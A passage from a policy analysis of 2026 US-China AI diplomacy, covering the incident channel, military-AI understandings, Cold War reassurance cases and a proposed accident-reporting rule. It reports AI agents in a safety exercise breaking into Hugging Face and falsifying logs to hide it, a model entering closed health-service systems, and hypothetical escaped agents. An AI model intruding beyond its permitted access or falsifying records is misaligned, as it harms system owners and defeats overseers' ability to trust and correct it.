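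Bessent said in May that the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks, Quartz (2026) reported. They took about four months to begin. In late July the two sides had still not agreed on the attendees, venue or agenda. China was consulting its ministries about whom to send, and wanted technical rather than political talks. This was a change from 2024, when Chinese diplomats led the delegation in Geneva and used the meeting to protest chip controls.

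The American side changed too. Domino Theory reported that Bessent, who was also negotiating with Beijing over tariffs, soybeans and magnets, would probably lead the talks. Having one person in charge of both subjects makes it easier to trade one for the other, so a Chinese official had some reason to treat an American offer on AI safety as part of a commercial bargain.

On 24 September, the day after Xi landed in Washington, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue under this plan. Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

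According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July. Because they read the request as a sign of weakness rather than goodwill, it gave them no reason to trust Washington more. They also expected more American controls, and the Commerce Department issued some in November.

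### The September texts

The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Point | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
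| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two texts are worded so similarly that officials must have negotiated them line by line. Under the method for comparing readouts, both governments have therefore accepted every point in the table, which is more than either accepted at Geneva. Neither text requires any reporting.

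AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's term for AI. The State Council continued to write "AI". The difference is trivial in itself, but it shows that an American account of what Xi had agreed to went further than Beijing's own text.

### What an incident channel needs

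In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. In June, an OpenAI model had entered closed parts of a statistics service run for Australia's public health insurance scheme, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records.

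Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission would be a likely reason to use the channel. If an agent being tested at a Chinese company escaped and entered an American hospital's computers, four arrangements would have to work for a warning to reach Washington in time.

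1. The company has to tell its own government. It may prefer to keep quiet, so Triolo thinks both countries first need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents.

2. Chinese officials have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on, which requires a threshold that both governments have accepted. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, a break-in that did no lasting damage would probably go unreported. Under Triolo's it would count.

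3. Somebody has to send the message, and somebody has to answer it. Triolo suggests technical staff in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

4. The message has to help the Americans find and stop the agent without giving away how the model works or how the company tests it. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects such information.

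The side receiving a notice also needs to know how to respond. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries share neither criteria for giving notice nor an understanding of how to respond, so one might mistake a technical accident for an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) summarises his argument.

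| Part of the channel | Public record in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agreement in principle | Both governments have published it |
| Domestic reporting by companies | Triolo describes it as something both governments would first need |
| Threshold for notifying the other side | Not announced |
| Named staff | Not announced |
| Protection of sensitive detail | No terms announced |
| What the receiver does after an alert | Not announced |

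The governments may have settled some of this in private. On the public record, the channel is still an agreement to build one.

### A promise to report and an actual report

A hostile government could easily have promised this channel. It would get credit for the promise at once and could decide later whether to call. Sending an actual warning would be much harder, because the government would have to admit that a laboratory had lost control of its own system, show a rival where its security was weak, and give hawks in the other capital an argument for new restrictions. It would have a further reason to stay silent if the escaped agent had used methods it hoped to use itself.

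The value of a warning depends on its timing. If the Americans have already traced the agent to China, a message calling it an accident is weak evidence, because a government that had sent the agent deliberately would use the same excuse. A warning about something the Americans had not yet noticed is much harder to explain as a trick. The figures below are guesses about how likely each type of government is to act, with a receiver who starts at 0.30.

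| Act | Benign sender | Hostile sender | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises a channel | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.33 |
| Reports an accident that the rival has already traced | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.33 |
| Reports an accident that the rival has not noticed | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.68 |

Both of the summer's incidents began with an American company's models, which suggests that Washington might have more to report than Beijing. That may be because American companies run more capable agents, or because they and American journalists disclose more. But on 20 November Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, Epoch Times). He may have meant only deliberate attacks. If American officials think this way about accidents too, they would take a Chinese warning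 as a confession, so Beijing would be unwise to send one.

### Trump's refusals

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position. When asked on 26 September, after the summit, about calls to slow the technology down, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to what he called the global warming hoax. He also ruled out joint work with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports these remarks.

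The refusal to share American advances is weak evidence of hostile intent, because a benign government would also protect its most valuable technology from a rival it did not trust. But it does limit what the dialogue can cover. The two sides can compare methods for testing models, as Bessent later proposed, but exchanging results from the newest American models now looks ruled out.

Trump's reluctance to add guardrails mostly shows how seriously he takes the dangers of AI, not how he would treat China. But his reason for refusing should worry Beijing more than the refusal. He described the American lead as something to keep, and after Shenzhen he said "whoever wins SI wins". This resembles the belief in a permanent lead that Graylin described in Washington. Trump gained nothing with Beijing by voicing it, so a Chinese official has good reason to think he means it.

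In September Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for regulation and for cooperation with China. Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering to help the United States. Each government had decided that talk of danger was a trick by the other, so even a sincere warning from its rival would have met the same suspicion.

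Xi was milder in public. He told Trump in Washington that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and guard against misuse together, and that AI should always remain under human control. He gave up little by saying this, because China was behind in AI and an agreement on restraint would have held the United States back more.

Trump's position shifted in November. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his position with Xi's. On 20 November, back at the White House, he said AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would make "some joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), an NPR report, called this a significant change but found no details of what the guardrails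 would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. He also told Fox News that he wanted only moderate regulations, and none that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

Domestic politics could explain the change. Trump had just replaced the White House cyber director because of a series of technology outages, and voters in both parties had turned against data centres in the midterm elections. American lawmakers and some chief executives had been asking for restraint since September, so promising restraint exposed him to much less criticism than the H200 sales had. The promise would have been worth more if he had named even one rule that American companies would have to follow.

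### The exchange due in November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private group in New York, that he expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports him saying that they had already agreed to set up the alert channel, but *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, describes the channel as something the Americans hoped to build with China. On 17 November, a day before the summit opened, neither government had announced a date for a separate AI session.

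The presidents met on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI always under human control. The article does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel. It attributes the AI statement to Xi alone, but reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship.

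Neither government appears to have announced that a separate session of the dialogue took place in November, or published anything from one. They may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, or officials may have met privately.

The Board of Trade, which the two governments set up after the May summit to manage tariff cuts, has made more visible progress. It first met by video on 13 November and planned a session on agriculture soon after. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that starting with something easy can build trust. But both sides profit from farm sales whatever they think of each other, so progress there is poor evidence that AI talks will follow.

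### What Bessent said about military AI

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on CNBC on 20 November in two slightly different ways. He first said that people should always have a part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and he ruled out letting SI act on its own in major military actions. Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

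The first wording covers every military decision, including a drone's choice of a single target, while the second covers only the start of a major operation. Under the second, a general could approve an offensive and then let software choose the targets. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved", so a person who approves a machine's recommendation after a few seconds could count as involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice.

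China does not appear to have confirmed the understanding. Xinhua's account has no military clause, and no written statement after the talks included it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) repeated Xi's general sentence about human control, but he had said almost the same thing at the White House in September.

There are several possible reasons for Beijing's silence. Xi may have agreed to the point in conversation but not wanted to commit his armed forces in writing. Beijing may have thought the point too obvious to report. Or Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark into a military commitment. The last explanation has some support, since the White House had also overstated Xi's acceptance of the term "super intelligence". Beijing published the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons on the day the two presidents agreed to it, so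 its silence after Shenzhen also counts against a firm agreement.

A strict version of the understanding would require both armed forces to give up a lot. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its enemies. Frudd notes that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and accountability in military AI, but Congress has not passed them.

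The version Bessent described would require almost no change, because presidents and senior commanders already order major operations themselves. As with the nuclear statement, a hostile American government would have been nearly as willing as a benign one to announce it, so a Chinese official who put the probability of a benign government at 0.30 should raise it to about 0.31. There is no Chinese military commitment to assess yet.

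Liao agrees with the principle, but wants defined limits on which decisions must stay with humans, so that commanders under pressure do not simply defer to machines. He also thinks researchers have too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, governments will find it hard to write limits precise enough for a rival to notice a breach.

### Scores

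The dialogue and the channel came from the same negotiation, so they count as one piece of evidence even though they have separate columns here.

| | AI dialogue, both sides | Incident channel, both sides | Shenzhen understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Weak: a promise to exchange views | Weak: no public duty to report anything | Weak for the US: it describes how major operations already begin. China has not confirmed it |
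| Reception | Weak: Chinese commentators saw American fear, and Washington tightened chip controls | Weak: polite words, and no warning known to have passed through it | Weak: Beijing repeated a general sentence |
| Durability | Too early | Too early | Too early |
| Rival explanations | Weak: both leaders wanted a successful summit | Weak: each side needs warning of the other's accidents | Weak: Bessent wanted a result to report |

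Beijing renewed its suspension of the minerals ban on 24 November, five days after Shenzhen. This would raise the grade for reception if the AI talks had caused it, but the trade truce is a better explanation.

### Whether a thin channel can grow

Several American experts think the September agreement is slight but worth having. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but said a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of CSET called a conversation about each side's view of the risks "the low-hanging fruit". Chris McGuire, the former US official who later criticised the list of approved chip buyers, thought the September results might already be near the most the relationship allows. In his view, China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation on AI difficult.

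The main argument for starting small is that officials can't set up a working relationship in the middle of a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that working teams should now put the presidents' understandings into practice.

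*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, takes as its main model the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. It finds that such dialogues survive when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow, and both sides see practical or strategic value in them. The incident channel has a narrow subject, and both sides see value in it. The wider dialogue is broad, covering all of AI's "risks and benefits", and the governments have set only one date for it, which may already have slipped.

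Beijing suspended meetings under the maritime agreement, along with other military channels, during the Taiwan dispute of August 2022, when an accident at sea or in the air would have been most dangerous. The meetings resumed only in 2024. An AI channel could lapse in the same way. Technical staff who deal only with incidents might be easier to leave in place than diplomats, but the two countries have not tested this.

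An expert named Teng told China Daily that cooperation on shared risks "is not a concession; it is responsible self-protection". If he is right, the channel has a good chance of lasting, because each government would keep it for its own safety. But its existence would then offer little reassurance, since even a hostile government would want to know when a rival's AI agent is operating out of control in its hospitals. The channel would begin to reassure only if one side used it to report something embarrassing that the other did not know.

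Two months without visible progress is a short time for this relationship. The Board of Trade first met about six months after the May summit, even though it deals with sales that both governments want. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

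## What a costlier move would contain

Nearly every US–China move on AI since 2023 gets a weak grade for cost. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up much more to reassure each other several times late in the Cold War, with very different results.

### Three sacrifices from the Cold War

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. Over the next few years the United States destroyed its stocks and turned part of its main germ warfare laboratory over to cancer research. Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons had much military use for a country with nuclear weapons, so the sacrifice was real but limited. The announcement was public, but Soviet officials could not be sure that no secret laboratory remained.

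The Soviet Union responded by doing the opposite. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates its decision to build a new generation of germ weapons, using genetic engineering, to between 1969 and 1971. According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of the weapons programme at the end of 1971. In April 1972 Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention. American and Soviet negotiators had dropped the on-site inspections included in an earlier British draft. A nominally civilian organisation hid much of the work, and the outside world did not learn of it until 1989.

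Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American threats, and articles by eminent Western authors suggested that American germ weapons research was continuing. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg found that American intelligence operatives also spread false stories of a secret programme after the real one had ended. These stories may have led Moscow to expand anthrax production. But Soviet biologists also wanted money for genetics, and the generals wanted any technology the West had, so the Soviet programme might have grown anyway. The Soviet documents remain classified, and Zilinskas relies largely on interviews with former weapons scientists.

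Mikhail Gorbachev's move was easier to see. On 7 December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth, without waiting for a treaty. He promised to disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and to withdraw units trained for assault landings and river crossings, according to an American intelligence memorandum published by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. An army needs river-crossing units mainly to advance, so a government planning an invasion would have been reluctant to lose them. He also promised to cut 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft from Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union, and Western satellites could show whether the tanks had left.

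Many in Washington still doubted Gorbachev. Soviet forces in Europe would remain larger than NATO's, and some officials under the new president, George H. W. Bush, suspected a scheme to separate the United States from allies such as West Germany (Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*). Italian officials had a different worry, telling an American envoy that voters who felt safer would not pay for defence, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018). In late May 1989 the administration was still describing Soviet arms proposals as part of a public relations offensive, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. Days later Bush proposed that both countries reduce their troops in Europe to equal numbers. The National Security Archive judges that American reluctance lost at least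 a year of possible arms reductions.

The last case moved much faster. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar pledges, which covered about 75% of Soviet tactical nuclear weapons. The CIA guessed that he had acted so quickly and broadly mainly to impress Washington, because he needed to reassert his leadership after the coup. It doubted that he could carry out the pledges and expected him to ask for American help, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. Neither side could inspect the other's warheads, and American officials later accused Russia of not fully keeping its word.

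| | Nixon's renunciation, 1969 | Gorbachev's troop cuts, 1988 | Bush's nuclear withdrawals, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Middling: a whole class of weapons, but of limited use to a nuclear power | Strong: forces that an invasion would have needed | Middling: thousands of warheads, but less useful once the Warsaw Pact had dissolved |
| Reception | Weak: Moscow secretly expanded its own programme | Middling: after almost six months, Bush offered to cut his own troops | Strong: Gorbachev gave up most of his tactical weapons |
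| Durability | Strong: later presidents kept to it | Strong: the withdrawals continued through the revolutions of 1989 | Strong: it outlasted the Soviet Union |
| Rival explanations | Middling: a wish to stop poorer countries acquiring a cheap weapon | Middling: a failing economy | Middling: fear that warheads would go astray |

Gorbachev's grade for cost is debatable, because he could spare some of his tanks. But he specified which forces would leave and from where, so Western analysts could check his promise item by item, and they still took months to act on it. Beijing's silence a few weeks after the Shenzhen summit would therefore show little about its beliefs, even if Washington had offered a major concession.

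### The strategic restraint proposals

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) start from the fear that AI could give one country a decisive advantage. They ask how the United States, if it gained the power to destroy another state's independence, could convince that state that it would not do so. A rival that expected to lose its independence might start a war before the United States gained that power.

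In one adaptation of Fearon's model of signals, sunk costs cannot show that a state is benign. Suppose that war now would cost each side 10, and that a hostile United States could gain 50 by exploiting its lead later. It would accept any sunk cost up to 60 to avoid being attacked in the meantime. A benign United States, which gains nothing from exploitation, would accept at most 10 before preferring to fight. The hostile government would therefore accept any cost that the benign one would. A sunk cost is the same for both, whereas holding back, in Kydd's model, costs a hostile state more than a benign one.

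A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the United States would lose more from the penalty than the 50 it stood to gain by exploiting its lead, even a hostile government would hold back, and the rival would not need to know whether the government was hostile. But a large enough penalty is hard to find. American voters may not mind a broken promise to a rival, and a country with overwhelming power could ignore foreign opinion.

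Intentions may also change. In the model, the rival refrains from attacking only if the chance that a benign United States later turns hostile is no greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from being conquered. If conquest would be 20 times as bad as war, the limit is 5%. A Chinese official who saw how far American policy moved in January 2025 might easily put the chance above that.

The paper suggests combining several measures, since each would probably be too weak alone. The last three in the table are speculative.

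| Measure | How it would reassure | Difficulty that the paper acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| Write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave | Officials would have to change a public text before using the models for conquest | Developers cannot yet make models follow such documents reliably |
| Build limits on dangerous capabilities into AI chips | Some uses would become impossible | The technology may take several years, and general research could still produce weapons |
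| Give Congress more say over first strikes and covert action | One president would find it harder to act alone | Existing proposals define war in ways that a short, unmanned attack might escape |
| Allow less secrecy around weapons derived from AI | More members of Congress would know about them | The change might tell rivals that such weapons are coming |
| Keep American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control | The host could seize or destroy them after an attack | Powerful AI might make the chips a trivial loss, or help the United States to take them back |
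| Build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack | Nobody could use them to strike first | Either side might deceive the sensors, and the rest of the arsenal would stay unrestricted |
| Shut down important military systems automatically after a first strike | The punishment would not depend on anyone's decision | An enemy could fake the trigger, and new systems might lack it |

The proposal to keep chips abroad most resembles Gorbachev's tank withdrawals, because a rival could find out where the chips are. It also conflicts with current American policy, which tries to keep control of advanced chips wherever they go.

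Patell and Guest think that real rivals would be easier to reassure than the one in their model. China doesn't know whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States would get one, or whether it would use it. Suppose, as a guess, that a Chinese official put these probabilities at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5. The chance of conquest would be 7.5%, above the 5% limit. If restraint measures lowered the probability of use only to 0.3, the chance of conquest would fall to 4.5%, and the official would no longer favour war, even without trusting Washington.

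Other researchers have proposed less drastic steps. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists transparency and technology sharing among the ways to make peace more attractive to a rival than attack. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, through watermarks, separate hardware or specific safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to rich markets. A hostile state could mark some of its military systems and disguise others, so the marks would be reassuring only if outsiders had a good chance of detecting unmarked military systems.

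CSET warns that transparency conflicts with security, and that signals from governments and companies can contradict each other, as American signals did after 1969. It recommends rehearsing signals in exercises and in talks with rivals to learn how the other side would read them.

There are fewer proposals for China. Patell and Guest leave open how their ideas would apply to other countries. Freeman suggests that Beijing could be more open about its military advances, and rates the cost as high because Chinese leaders prefer secrecy. The technical exchanges that Xiao recommends would require much less of either government.

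### A worked design: reporting accidents to the rival

The incident channel agreed in September 2026 puts no public duty on either government to report anything. Suppose Washington adopted the following rule, whatever Beijing did.

1. American companies must tell a named federal office within 24 hours of finding that one of their AI agents has entered someone else's computers without permission.

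2. If the computers are in China, the office must notify its Chinese counterpart within 72 hours, whether or not anyone there has noticed.

3. The notice gives the network addresses that the agent used, the times, and the files that it reached. It leaves out the model's design and the company's test methods.

4. Within 60 days the office sends a further notice saying what the company has changed.

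5. The office publishes the number of notices each year.

The companies would face embarrassment, lawsuits and lost customers. The administration would have to answer hawks in Congress, and Beijing could quote the notices against it. American intelligence agencies would also lose an excuse. Today, if Chinese technicians caught an American agency's AI agent in their network, Washington could call it a laboratory accident. Under the rule, an intrusion without a notice would look deliberate. A government that planned to attack China with AI agents would be especially unwilling to give up that excuse. But a benign United States would also spy on China, so its agencies would object too, and many benign administrations would decline to adopt the rule.

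Washington would also gain from the rule. Chinese technicians might help stop a runaway AI agent, Beijing might send warnings in return, and the duty to report would push companies to be more careful. These gains would offset some of what Washington gives up, so the rule deserves a middling grade at most.

A hostile administration could adopt the rule but report only small accidents that Chinese technicians were likely to find anyway, and keep quiet about those that reached something valuable. Beijing could check because much of the evidence would be on its own computers. Its technicians could look up the addresses and times given in the notices in their logs, and compare the notices with intrusions they had traced themselves. They couldn't check intrusions they never detected, so the rule would depend on China's ability to detect them.

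The following figures are guesses. They cover accidents that Washington knows about and assume a Chinese official who initially puts the chance that the United States is benign at 0.30.

| What happens | Probability if benign | Probability if hostile | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule: Washington reports an accident that Beijing had missed | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.68 |
| No rule: Washington stays silent, and Beijing finds out | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
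| Rule in force: Washington reports an accident that Beijing had missed | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.56 |
| Rule in force: Washington stays silent, and Beijing finds out | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.06 |

The rule makes a single report less convincing, because a hostile government would now send some reports to avoid being caught in a breach. But it also makes silence much more damaging and should lead to more reports. Two reports from separate decisions would raise the official's belief from 0.30 to 0.79.

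Beijing could exploit the rule by using the notices to study how American agents break into networks, demanding more and more detail, or treating each notice as a confession. Fixing the contents in advance would help, as would a clause saying that a notice admits no legal liability. Washington could exploit the rule by sending a notice after its spies had copied what they wanted. The list of files offers some protection, since it would be hard to claim that an agent went straight to missile designs by accident. The next president could revoke a rule made by presidential order, so Congress would have to pass it as a law for it to have much value beyond January 2029.

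### Whether such moves are wise

Many American officials and lawmakers believe that a lead in AI protects the country better than any gesture of reassurance. They argue that a country far ahead can deter attacks and has time to recover from its mistakes. China's intentions may change quickly, but on this view an advantage in chips protects the United States whatever China intends. Giving up part of the lead to improve Beijing's opinion of the United States would therefore be a mistake, because Washington controls its lead but can't control what Beijing thinks.

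Patell and Guest answer that restraint is meant to benefit the United States by making an attack on it less likely. They point out that during the Cold War, Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of the ability to win. The disagreement is largely about how likely a preventive attack is, and they note that scholars differ widely on this. A restraint measure that does one-thousandth as much harm as such a war is worth taking if it lowers the chance of war by more than a tenth of a percentage point. This arithmetic supports measures that give up little, such as accident reports, much better than it supports giving up the lead itself.

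Critics also expect the rival to accept the concession and offer nothing in return. Zilinskas quotes the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev telling colleagues in 1971, "We communists have to string along with the capitalists for a while." Brezhnev wanted Western credit and technology until his country was strong enough to press its demands. A Chinese leadership that expected to catch up in AI would have the same reason to be patient. More generally, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, whom Patell and Guest quote, write that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them."

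Chinese leaders have a similar argument for not going first. Gorbachev's concessions eventually won Western trust, but the Soviet Union collapsed three years after his speech. The troop cuts were not the main cause, but Xi has long treated the collapse as a warning to his party, and no Chinese official would want to be compared with Gorbachev.

The best reply is to choose sacrifices that the sender can bear even if the rival gives nothing back. Moscow's deception after 1969 was extreme, yet the United States still had its nuclear deterrent and had lost only a weapon it barely wanted. An American accident rule would also meet this standard, since warning a Chinese hospital about a runaway agent would not weaken the United States much if Beijing never did the same, but allowing China the newest chips would not. A sacrifice that is easy to bear is also weaker evidence, though, which is why Nixon's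 move earned only a middling grade for cost.

The hardest objection to answer is that a rival cannot see restraint in software. It would have to believe both that the models it knows about are harmless and that no others exist. Patell and Guest accept that verifying either claim is extremely difficult, and that anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can cheaply remove its trained refusals. A government can avoid part of this problem by choosing acts that give the rival evidence, such as a notice the rival can match against its own logs. But the objection still stands on the question of what a government would do with an overwhelming lead, because a rival can learn very little about that from accident reports.
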